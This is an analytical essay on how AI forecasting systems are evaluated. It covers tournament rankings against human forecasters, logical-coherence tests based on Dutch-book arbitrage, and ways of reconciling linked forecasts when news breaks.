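Bots have risen quickly in the Metaculus Cup. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, reports that Preseen's system came third in the Spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the Summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville calls these "exhibition results" rather than the results of strict head-to-head contests.

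A popular explanation is that bots win because they can reread the news on dozens of questions every day without tiring, which most people can't do. De Neufville says that Preseen's agent followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels and read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Under the Cup's scoring rule, checking the news this often could put a bot ahead of people with better judgment, as in the election example.

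Results for Metaculus' own bots show how much a high rank can depend on effort. In each of three Cups, Metaculus ranked one bot against all participants, then against only those who had forecast on more than 75% of the questions.

| Cup | Model | Rank among all | Rank among frequent participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
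| Spring 2026 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The bot's rank is the same in both columns, so everyone who beat it had also answered most of the questions. In spring 2026, it placed in the top 3% overall but in the lower half of frequent participants. These were simple bots on older models, so the best systems' results may depend less on how many questions they answer. The comparison adjusts only for the number of questions people answered, not for how often they revised their answers.

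A researcher could separate speed from judgment by entering two copies of a bot in the same Cup, one that updates every hour and one that updates once a week. The difference between their scores would measure the value of speed. The researcher could then compare the weekly copy with people who also revise about once a week. Metaculus could also separate speed from judgment in past Cups by rescoring a bot as if it had revised its forecasts only when a human rival did.

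Nobody seems to have published either test. FutureSim comes close by running the same model with and without daily news, but it has no human competitors.

The bot tournaments provide indirect evidence about speed, because forecasters can't update there after the close. The top bots nearly tied with the Pros, so speed can't be the bots' only strength. But Preseen's results are consistent with speed mattering. On the 99 questions that bots and Pros shared in spring 2026, the company's best bot averaged 19.3 points, behind nine of the ten Pros. Preseen may have placed higher in the Cup because it updated often, because most of its opponents there were weaker than the Pros, or because it entered a different version of its system.

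A bot in the Cup may also react to news by copying people's forecasts. Metaculus usually shows the crowd's current forecast while a question is still open, and that forecast has ranked among the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. A bot that copied it every hour would respond to most news without having to read the news itself.

### Forecasts that lean on market prices

The same difficulty affects ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A test of whether the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41.

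However, the superforecasters and the AI systems did not answer the same questions. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with later AI forecasts. It warns that this comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

One of the benchmark's two sources of questions has little to do with breaking news. Programs generate these "dataset questions" from series such as share prices and economic statistics, where looking up past values helps a great deal. By July, a preliminary table ranked 17 submissions above the superforecasters on these questions.

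"Market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on these, the first system to do so. Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that some market questions are really data questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. It also cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with market prices. A system that follows prices so closely will react to news only after traders do.

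Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute, but another analysis supports its position. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous post from August 2026, examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench. It found that 442 scored worse than the market price they had been shown and that none demonstrably beat it. Murphy's belief-state system scored higher than the crowd's forecast in its own test, so research can improve on a market price. Still, a good score on market questions is weak evidence that a system can respond to news by itself.

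### Trading contests

Trading for profit rewards speed more directly than a tournament does. The founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Even if the figure is right, the profit could have come from reading news quickly, judging it well, or finding prices that were inconsistent with each other. A record of each trade and the time of the news behind it would help distinguish these explanations.

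Some betting contests don't test reactions to news during an event. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast each of the tournament's 104 matches. Each model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placed a virtual $100 bet. After the match, it received the final score and reviewed its forecast. This design can test whether a model learns from one match to the next, but not whether it would change its forecast correctly after a red card.

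### How much a near tie can hide

The bot tournaments suggest that a team of the best bots, given 90 minutes to answer a question, can now use the available news about as well as a team of Pros. They don't show that the bots do equally well when news has just broken, because an average over many ordinary questions can hide a few large failures.

Suppose important news broke shortly before the close on 5 of the 99 questions that bots and Pros shared in spring, and that on each one the Pros moved from 16% to the right forecast of 46% while the bots stayed at 16%. The bots would lose an expected 24.7 points on each of the five, but only 1.25 points per question across all 99. That happens to equal their actual spring score, which was not significantly different from zero. Bots could therefore have missed every piece of breaking news and still nearly tied the Pros.

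The scoring rules also barely penalize a forecaster for changing its forecast without reason. If the right forecast is 46% throughout and a bot swings between 41% and 51% every day, it loses only about half a point on average. A researcher would need the bot's whole sequence of forecasts to detect the swings, and its answers to linked questions at the same moment to detect contradictions.

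## Tests that find contradictions between linked forecasts

Unlike tournament scoring, a test for contradictions between forecasts doesn't require any question to have resolved. An evaluator can therefore test a forecaster hours after news breaks, while people are still relying on its answers. Evaluators can also test forecasts about the distant future. Andrews and Sarkar tested forecasts of stock returns ten years ahead, and Paleka and colleagues wrote 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028.

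### Putting a price on a contradiction

In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr showed that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 broke simple rules, such as the one for an event and its complement. Paleka and colleagues extended this work into an automated test with three steps:

1. GPT-4o turns questions from forecasting sites and news articles into logically linked sets. For example, it may add a question's negation, or ask whether two events will both happen. Further model calls choose related pairs and reject sets without the intended link.
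2. The forecaster answers each question separately.
3. A program calculates the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers.

At fixed prices, a trader who found a Dutch book could make an unlimited profit by betting more. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume a market whose prices move as the trader bets. Moving an event's price from p to p′ earns the trader ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its complement, the most the trader can guarantee is:

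−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This is zero when a and b add up to 1. In the earlier example, a forecaster gave 0.5 to Trump winning an election and 0.7 to someone else winning, which implies 0.3 for Trump. The trader does best by moving both prices to a consistent pair, about 0.396 for Trump and 0.604 for anyone else. This earns about 0.043 whoever wins.

A check counts as failed if the trader's profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly what forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation produce. The same gap produces a larger profit near certainty. Forecasts of 0.01 and 0.89 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but the profit is 0.057 because the second forecast implies a probability of 0.11 for the event, 11 times as high as the first.

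### Which checks predict accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested ten rules on forecasters that used eight older models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. None of the forecasters could search the web. The table shows how strongly violations of each rule correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means forecasters with larger violations tended to be less accurate. The last column gives the share of checks that o1-mini failed on questions from forecasting sites.

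| Rule | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% |
| P(A and B) is within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% |
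| P(A or B) is within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% |
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% |
| P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% |

The last rule, the law of total probability, exposes a stale election forecast after news of the leader's illness. Violations of it predicted accuracy poorly here. A second measure compares each violation with the error that random noise would cause. With that measure, the correlation between violations and accuracy rose to 0.77 on site questions but only to 0.06 on news questions.

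The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of 40 (ten rules, two sets of questions and two measures), and each was calculated from only about a dozen forecasters. Some of the relationship reflects better models doing better at most things. The forecasters' Brier scores also correlated with their models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, at 0.55 for site questions and 0.38 for news questions.

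Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve forecasts by removing the arbitrage. Their system had GPT-4o mini forecast a question and its negation, then replaced its answer with the trader's consistent price. The system could also apply the same correction to the corrected forecasts. With four layers of correction on news questions, the share of failed negation checks fell from 43% to 9%. But failures of the rule for "A and B" rose from 20% to 65%, and accuracy didn't reliably improve.

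Correcting for all ten rules would take 49 model calls per question, and each further layer would multiply that by 49, so the researchers tested only a few combinations. Correcting for many rules at once might work better.

### Finding every contradiction in a set

Checking forecasts in pairs can miss contradictions among three or more. For example, if three mutually exclusive outcomes are each forecast at 40%, any two add up to a possible 80%, but all three add up to 120%. Andrews and Sarkar used a method that finds any contradiction within a set of forecasts.

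One test used 100 pairs of a stock and a date in late 2025. For each pair, each model received the stock's returns for the previous 60 trading days. The test divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, such as a return in either of the middle two ranges. Each model forecast every event in a separate session.

A linear program then finds the bets for or against the 14 events that maximize the trader's profit in the worst of the four possible outcomes, while keeping the total amount bet at or below 1. By de Finetti's theorem, this maximum worst-case profit is zero only if the forecasts are coherent.

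The 15 models had similar accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but their incoherence varied about a hundredfold. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with a guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit bet for someone betting against its forecasts. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with a guaranteed profit of 0.199. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, some models' training data may have covered the dates in the test, which would make their accuracy look better than it was.

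In further experiments, Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts were more incoherent when the questions had richer logical links. They compared two kinds of sets, each with eight questions about two stocks. In the linked sets, four of the questions split one event into all its possible cases, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. The other sets had no such complete split. The guaranteed profit was 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and a similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.002.

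### Irrelevant details and fresh news

Andrews and Sarkar also added a short note from the person asking for the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the seven notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent, and the worst increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The two largest effects came from a note expressing optimism and one in which a self-described non-expert guessed a probability of around 70%.

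A guess of 70% could cause contradictions. Suppose the model would normally give an event 30% and its complement 70%, and the note pulls each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The first forecast rises to 34% and the second stays at 70%, for a total of 104%. A trader could then guarantee a profit of 0.02 per unit bet, about ten times the model's usual average.

Real news had a similar effect. Naming the company increased incoherence slightly, and adding a headline about it from the same day increased incoherence by a large and statistically significant amount. A headline, unlike the coffee, can be relevant to a stock's return, but the model saw the same headline with all 14 questions, so a coherent forecaster would have kept its answers consistent when revising them.

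These results suggest but don't establish that prompts full of fresh news make AI forecasters contradict themselves more. Like the notes, news articles contain emotional language, unrelated numbers and other people's predictions. The effect could be stronger in a working system, where each linked question has its own search and so its own distractions. It could also be weaker, because GPT-OSS-120B dates from August 2025 and newer models may ignore such details. Even a tenfold increase left its forecasts only about two percentage points from a coherent set.

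### How incoherent are current forecasters?

According to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, simple logical checks catch only very bad forecasters, and frontier agents "rarely fail them outright". The company doesn't give a failure rate. Its agents use recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and each spends several minutes researching a question.

Yuan and colleagues found large violations in a forecaster that used GPT-5.1 with web search and also answered each question separately. Its probabilities for an event and its complement missed a total of 100% by a root-mean-square average of 22 percentage points. For sets of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, the average miss was 47 points. Badly written questions are unlikely to explain this, because the researchers checked 150 question sets by hand and found no logical mistakes.

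The two claims may still be compatible, because a root-mean-square average gives extra weight to large errors. Suppose a forecaster misreads one negated question in 20 and gives 98% to both an event and its opposite. Its root-mean-square average would be about 21 points even if every other pair added up to 100%. FutureSearch could reasonably say that this forecaster rarely fails.

The questions also differed. Yuan and colleagues had a model write a complement for almost every question. FutureSearch explains in *The shared world model behind every forecast* that most questions in its benchmark have no related question whose forecast could contradict theirs. It also acknowledges that an agent answering one question at a time can give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that total more than 100%. Such an agent can also answer the same question differently an hour later through random variation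 alone.

Filbry and colleagues counted failures instead of averaging their size. They asked three models for forecasts on sets of related events based on ForecastBench questions. When the models answered in separate conversations, more than half the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When each model answered a whole set in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These rates are imprecise because there were only ten sets for each rule, and they don't measure how serious the failures were because even a tiny gap can allow a Dutch book.

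Andrews and Sarkar saw the same contrast. When GPT-OSS-120B forecast all 14 events in one query, its incoherence almost disappeared. Models therefore seem able to apply the rules when they can see their other answers. When they can't, their forecasts can be badly inconsistent. In an example from Kotawala (2026), separate components assigned probabilities of 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71 to four outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, so the probabilities added up to 2.50 instead of 1.

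Forecasts made in separate conversations don't always contradict each other. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven recent models short sets of fictional records and asked each question in a separate call. For every model, the probabilities of the possible answers typically added up to within two percentage points of 100%. All the calls about a given case contained the same records, so differences in evidence couldn't cause contradictions.

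Some of these models did worse on the law of total probability, which Potash tested with problems much like judging conflicting news reports. In one, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from past reports whether one of them is careful or careless. The correct probability that the paper is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the paper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall probability is therefore:

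0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

On average, the direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within two percentage points of the value implied by their other answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger contradictions on some problems, and these persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

The contradictions also helped flag inaccurate answers. Each model's direct answers were, on average, two to five times as far from the truth when they strongly contradicted its other answers as when they fitted them closely. This is more useful for breaking news than a correlation across forecasters, because it can help an operator decide which answers to recheck. However, a contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. For Gemini, the direct answer was usually less accurate than the value implied by its other answers, while for Haiku and DeepSeek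 the implied value was usually less accurate.

Results also depend on how researchers obtain a model's probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the sum of Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for a claim and its negation differed from 1 by 0.122 when the model stated them in words, and by 0.293 when researchers took them from its internal probabilities for the first token of its answer.

The evidence gives little support to a general claim that current forecasters are coherent, though it doesn't directly contradict FutureSearch. Potash's results suggest that recent models rarely break the simplest rules when every question comes with the same evidence. But those models did none of the research that a forecaster following breaking news has to do.

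We also can't assume that newer models are more coherent, since GPT-OSS-120B did better than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Andrews and Sarkar's test. FutureSearch could settle much of the disagreement by running its agents on Yuan and colleagues' question sets and publishing how often the agents fail and by how much.

### What a passing score can miss

Some combinations of forecasts are absurd without breaking any rule of probability. FutureSearch gives the example of an agent that puts 8% on Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine and 7% on Russia invading Austria. The second number is lower, as it should be, but together they imply an 88% chance that Austria would be among the targets if Russia invaded another European country. FutureSearch therefore uses a language model to look for implausible combinations as well as logical errors.

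A forecaster can also pass by giving useless answers. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything satisfies the rules for negation, rewording and total probability. Extreme confidence can also pass, because probabilities of 0% and 100% can be coherent even when they are wrong. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained small models to avoid Dutch books. In a 7-billion-parameter model, near-zero incoherence came with almost complete confidence on most items.

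For breaking news, the most important limitation of these tests is that they can't detect when all the forecasts are equally out of date. In the election example, if a forecaster never receives news of the leader's illness, its forecasts still agree with each other, so it passes every check.

FutureSearch argues that it "takes effort" to be consistent but wrong, because every forecast has to look reasonable and the errors have to agree with one another. But a forecaster that misses a news report can be consistent but wrong without any effort, because its forecasts all fit the world as it was before the report.

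### Testing before and after a news report

An evaluator could detect missed news and partial updates by running the same checks before and after a news report. Paleka and colleagues didn't include a separate check for updating, because three of their rules already cover conditional probabilities. But those rules compare answers given at the same moment, so they can't show whether the forecaster changes its forecasts when the news arrives.

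For the election example, the evaluator would ask for four probabilities: that the leader leaves, that there is an early election, that there is one if the leader leaves, and that there is one if the leader stays. The evaluator would then add the report of the illness and ask all four questions again in new sessions. The table shows how different forecasters might answer. The implied election forecast combines the answer about the leader leaving with the two conditional answers.

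| Forecast | Leader leaves | Early election | Implied election forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| After, full update | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 |
| After, partial update | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.46 | −0.30 |
| After, report missed | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| After, the link has changed | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |

A partial update creates a gap. A missed report doesn't, but the evaluator can spot it because the forecast for the leader's departure hasn't changed. The last row shows the earlier case, in which an election is less likely to follow a departure caused by illness. With the new conditional probabilities, the evaluator can avoid mistaking that judgment for a partial update.

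The test would need two controls. Repeating the questions without news would measure random variation, and adding an irrelevant article would measure the kind of distraction that Andrews and Sarkar found. If each answer varies independently with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the change in the gap has a standard deviation of about ten points. A single run could reveal the 30-point gap in the table, but reliably detecting a five-point gap would take at least 16 runs before the news and 16 after.

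The evaluator could also run the test in two ways. In the first, the model would receive the report with every question, which would show whether it can work out the consequences. In the second, the system would search for itself, which would show whether each run finds the report. A gap that appears only in the second version would suggest that the searches caused it, rather than the model's reasoning.

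Published experiments cover parts of this test. Andrews and Sarkar's headline experiment compared linked forecasts with and without news, but it measured their total incoherence, not whether each forecast moved by the right amount. In the EVOLVECAST experiments, models forecast before and after reading a headline, but only one question at a time. In *TimeSeek*, Shastri, Mostafa and Lee had ten models forecast 150 prediction-market questions at five points in time, with and without web search. They scored the forecasts for accuracy, not consistency between linked questions. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full test, which collects forecasts for linked questions, and their conditional probabilities, before and after a specific report.

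## Repairing linked forecasts while events unfold

When a check finds a contradiction, the simplest repair is to move all the probabilities to the nearest coherent set, the one that requires the smallest total squared change. Mathematicians call this a projection. It avoids having to decide which forecast to change.

Yuan and colleagues, who work at Bridgewater and MIT, use their example of a candidate's winning margin to show the weakness of projection. Suppose a forecaster gives a win by at least 1% a probability of 0.40 and a win by at least 5% a probability of 0.50, although the second implies the first. Projection sets both to 0.45. Whether that helps depends on the right probabilities, which nobody knows:

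| Right forecasts | Error on the 1% question | Error on the 5% question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.40 | Falls from 0.10 to 0.05 | Falls from 0.10 to 0.05 |
| 0.40 and 0.30 | Rises from 0 to 0.05 | Falls from 0.20 to 0.15 |

If the right forecasts are 0.40 and 0.30, projection makes a correct forecast wrong, but the total squared error still falls from 0.04 to 0.025. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves more generally that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better total score whatever happens. This holds under the Brier score and other scoring rules that reward honesty.

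Projection can make an accurate forecast worse when news breaks, because one forecast may be up to date and the other stale. Suppose a system gives the leader in the election example a 0.10 chance of leaving by March and a 0.20 chance of leaving by June. News of the illness should raise these to 0.60 and 0.65, but the system reruns only the March question, so the June forecast stays at 0.20. Projection then moves both forecasts to 0.40, which undoes two fifths of the correct March update. Trusting the newer forecast would work better here, but it would fail if the newer run had missed the report.

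### Reading the reasons behind each forecast

Yuan and colleagues' own method, published in November 2026, uses the forecaster's reasoning to decide which numbers to change. It has three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes questions related to the original one: its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of narrower and broader events. The average cluster has about seven questions, including the original.
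2. GPT-5.1 searches the web and forecasts each question separately. It also writes down its reasoning, with factors for and against the event and the main uncertainties.
3. A smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads every question, forecast and explanation in the cluster and gives a new probability for each question.

In the election example, one explanation might focus on how the party chooses its candidate and the other on the economy and the polls. A model that reads both can combine the evidence instead of just averaging the two forecasts.

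The researchers trained the Qwen model to forecast the original questions accurately, avoid contradictions, and stay close to GPT-5.1's forecasts, with about equal weight on each goal. They then tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between 10 May and 5 July 2026. Its Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.1517 to 0.1375, and the three measures of contradiction fell by between 82% and 90%.

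Some contradictions remained. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%, but they typically missed that total by 7 percentage points, down from 22. For larger sets of alternatives, the typical gap fell from 47 points to 15.

The table compares the method with simpler repairs and with versions that lack one of its parts. Negative numbers are improvements. "Totals" covers sets of probabilities that should add up to 100%, and "nesting" covers cases where one event implies another.

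| Method | Brier score | Violations: totals | Violations: nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Full method without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Trained model reads ten runs of one question | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 reads the cluster and its reasoning | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Average of ten runs of one question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
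| GPT-5.1 told to fix the contradictions, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The reasoning clearly matters, since the gain in accuracy fell to 2.7% without it. The linked questions seem to matter much less for accuracy, because a model that read ten explanations of the same question did almost as well as one that read explanations of related questions, and the difference was not statistically significant. The linked questions mainly made the forecasts more consistent.

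Reconciling forecasts may also help with oddly worded questions. A forecast of an event and a forecast of its opposite should be equally accurate, but GPT-5.1 scored 0.176 on the opposites and 0.152 on the originals. After reconciliation, it scored 0.141 on the opposites and 0.138 on the originals.

Part of the gain could come from leaked outcomes. The researchers limited GPT-5.1's searches to pages dated before each question's release and blocked prediction markets, but date filters often let later information through. A model that reads seven explanations is more likely to see one based on a leaked page than a model that reads only one. Averaging ten runs would have benefited in a similar way, so leakage is less likely to explain the differences between methods.

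Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that cost and running time kept them from reconciling large sets of forecasts. Their method also needs someone to supply the relationships between questions, and it handles only three kinds, which is a serious limit for breaking news. For example, a leader's departure makes an early election more likely but doesn't logically imply one, so the method has no rule connecting the two forecasts.

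### FutureSearch's shared world model

FutureSearch also tries to repair these looser connections. Its *Does each forecaster hold one world model?* describes a system that groups related questions into themes, adopts a single view of the world for each theme, and revises forecasts that don't fit that view. In the earlier example about Russia and Austria, a sensible repair would slightly raise the forecast for an invasion of any European country other than Ukraine and greatly lower the one for Austria.

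The idea predates language models. In 1966, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation built cross-impact matrices, grids that show how each event would change the probability of the others. In the 1980s, Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, in which a person draws the causal links between events and a computer works out how evidence about one affects the rest. A network with the election example's conditional probabilities would raise the election forecast from 0.16 to 0.46 as soon as someone changed the forecast for the leader. FutureSearch argues that both methods depended on scarce expert time because people had to build the links by hand and the world kept changing. Its system uses a language model to find the links instead.

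The company tested the system on BTF-3, its benchmark of resolved questions from May and June 2026. Agents research these questions using a frozen copy of the web. The review went through the forecasts in date order, so each repair used only questions the agent could already have seen.

FutureSearch measures an agent's inconsistency by how far the review moves its forecasts. The average revision ranged from 0.96 percentage points per question for an agent using Claude Opus 5 to 2.04 points for one using Claude Sonnet 5. Across nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The measure doesn't use outcomes, but it separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for Brier scores.

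Consistency may not fully explain this correlation. If the reviewing model is a good forecaster, it may move bad forecasts further than good ones even when the forecasts don't conflict with any others. Several of the nine agents also used the same underlying model with different software, so they aren't nine independent cases. A better test would compare the revisions the reviewing model makes when it sees each forecast alone with those it makes when it can also see related questions.

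The repairs improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031. Four of the gains were statistically significant. The least consistent agents tended to gain most. The review changed the forecasts on only a minority of questions, and the average gain on those was 0.0048.

Yuan and colleagues' gain of 0.0141 was much larger, but they started with a less capable model and created related questions for every original one. Both groups have a financial interest in forecasting, since Bridgewater invests money and FutureSearch sells forecasts and trades on prediction markets.

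FutureSearch's *World Modeling* describes a product that compares its agents' answer to a new question, once they have researched it, with the user's earlier forecasts and with forecasts that others have published. The user can switch this comparison off, for example to run the same question several times, because later answers otherwise move towards earlier ones. This effect keeps forecasts steady when there is little news, but after a major event it could pull a correct new forecast back towards several outdated ones.

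### What a check during breaking news would need

The Bridgewater and FutureSearch methods both start from a question. A check for breaking news would have to start from a report and find the forecasts it affects. There seems to be no published system that does all of this for forecasts, but research on forecasting, trading and agent memory suggests how to build each part. Combining the parts as follows is an inference from that work:

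1. **A trigger.** When the system makes a forecast, it writes down what news would change it, as in Merimi and colleagues' watch conditions. A program compares each new article with these conditions.
2. **A list of affected questions.** A broad scan followed by a stricter check, as in TRACE, could produce this list. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, a conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination can. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) would also include any checks that an earlier revision left unfinished.
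3. **One shared snapshot of the evidence.** Every question gets the same articles, saved at the same time. *Track or Follow?* (2026) describes trading agents that share only stores of information fixed at a point in time. For linked forecasts, this would prevent one run from finding the report while another misses it.
4. **A joint revision.** One model revises the affected forecasts together, using their reasoning, as in Yuan and colleagues' final step. It also needs to estimate the conditional probabilities again, in case the news has changed the links.
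5. **A record that allows reversal.** The system keeps the old forecasts and notes which article changed each one. The forecasting agent in *AlphaBet* (2026) has instructions to keep its existing evidence, add new claims to it and give the article's identifier for each retrieved fact. FutureSearch already stores every forecast before and after its review.

For the report of the leader's illness, the trigger might be a watch condition about the leader's health. The list would include the departure and election questions, and perhaps one on the country's exchange rate. A model would then read the same articles for all three questions, revise the forecasts together and save the old numbers.

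The list of affected questions is probably the hardest part to get right. Xiong and colleagues warn that their scan isn't guaranteed to find every hidden dependency. If the system misses the exchange-rate question, that forecast stays out of date even if the joint revision is perfect.

### Cost and speed

Research accounts for most of the cost. In The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, says a forecast costs $1 to $2. At that price, researching 48 linked questions again would cost about $50 to $100. Creating a cluster of seven questions for each of them, as Yuan and colleagues do, would raise this to about $350 to $700. FutureSearch's review costs a few dollars for a whole benchmark run, compared with a few thousand dollars for the run's research.

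A shared snapshot could reduce the amount of research needed, because the system would search once for all 48 questions. But the forecasts might get worse, as GPT-5.5's did in FutureSim when it had only the results of one simple search. An operator could quickly revise the forecasts together using the shared articles, then research the most important questions in full.

The repair should take minutes. A FutureSearch agent spends several minutes on a question, and many agents can work at once. The Qwen model in Yuan and colleagues' method answers each question with only "yes" or "no", and the method takes its forecast from the probability the model gives to "yes". Waiting for a report to become searchable, or for the next scheduled run, will often take longer. But even minutes can be too slow for trading. Schwarz describes a hedge fund that tried to trade on Bitcoin's volatility in the first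 300 seconds after news broke.

### When the first report is false

The main objection to linking forecasts is that a false report about one event can distort all of them. On 7 April 2025, a post on X started a rumor that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. The S&P 500 share index rose more than 7%, then lost nearly all the gain when the White House denied the story (Roberts, 2025, *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*).

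Established news organizations spread the rumor too. According to PolitiFact, CNBC showed the unconfirmed claim in an on-screen graphic and corrected it within about 20 minutes. Reuters published a story that credited CNBC, then withdrew it. A forecaster that found both reports might have treated them as independent and changed its forecasts for tariffs, inflation, interest rates and a recession.

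A forecaster that runs more often is more likely to pick up mistakes like this. If a false report stands for 20 minutes, a system that runs hourly has about a 33% chance of running during that time, while one that runs daily has about a 1.4% chance. Search tools that keep old copies of pages could still return the false report well after it is corrected.

Current models offer little protection against invented news. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions about share prices and other events. Adding a single invented article to a model's sources reversed most of the share-price forecasts that had pointed the other way. A genuine article in the same position changed the forecast only about a third as often. Average accuracy barely changed, because the invented articles sometimes pointed towards the right outcome.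 An operator watching only the Brier score could therefore miss the problem.

Those experiments tested one question at a time. The election example shows how linking forecasts could increase the error. Suppose the report of the illness is false, so the right forecasts remain 0.10 for the leader's departure and 0.16 for an election. A system that raises only the departure forecast, to 0.60, has an avoidable squared error of 0.25. If it also raises the election forecast to 0.46, the total avoidable error is 0.34.

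The link is equally valuable if the report is true, because it removes the 0.09 error that a system would make by leaving the election forecast at 0.16. If the system must either accept the report in full or ignore it, updating the election forecast is worthwhile whenever the report is more likely true than false. With 20 similar links, the possible gain and loss are both 20 times as large, but the break-even probability is still 50%.

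Links between forecasts make their errors occur together, which is dangerous for someone who relies on many of the forecasts at once. They also remove a warning sign, because a forecast that reacts alone to a false report may contradict the others and prompt someone to investigate. Once the system has made all the forecasts agree with the report, they pass every consistency check.

Schwarz describes a similar failure. After an export control suspended access to the AI model Claude Fable, he used FutureSearch to make 33 linked forecasts about what would happen next. Nearly all of them assumed that Americans would regain access before foreigners did, but access returned for everyone at once. Schwarz says he may have been unlucky, but he suspects that all his scenarios shared the same mistake.

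Agreement among AI systems is dangerous when they agree on bad information, but it isn't harmful in itself. In a market simulation, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that trading agents with similar behavior moved prices closer to fair value when they shared accurate information.

### Giving a report provisional weight

A system can give a report partial weight. If it assigns the report of the illness an 80% chance of being true, its best forecasts are 0.50 for the departure and 0.40 for the election. Each is a weighted average of the forecasts it would make if the report were true and if it were false.

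| Response to the report | Leader leaves | Early election | Expected avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.136 |
| Accept it in full | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.034 |
| Give it 80% weight | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.027 |

The last column shows the expected squared distance from the right forecasts, averaged over the two questions. The provisional forecasts are also coherent, since 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.40. They stay coherent for any number of linked questions, as long as the system uses the same 80% for all of them. If each run judges the report separately, the forecasts can contradict each other again.

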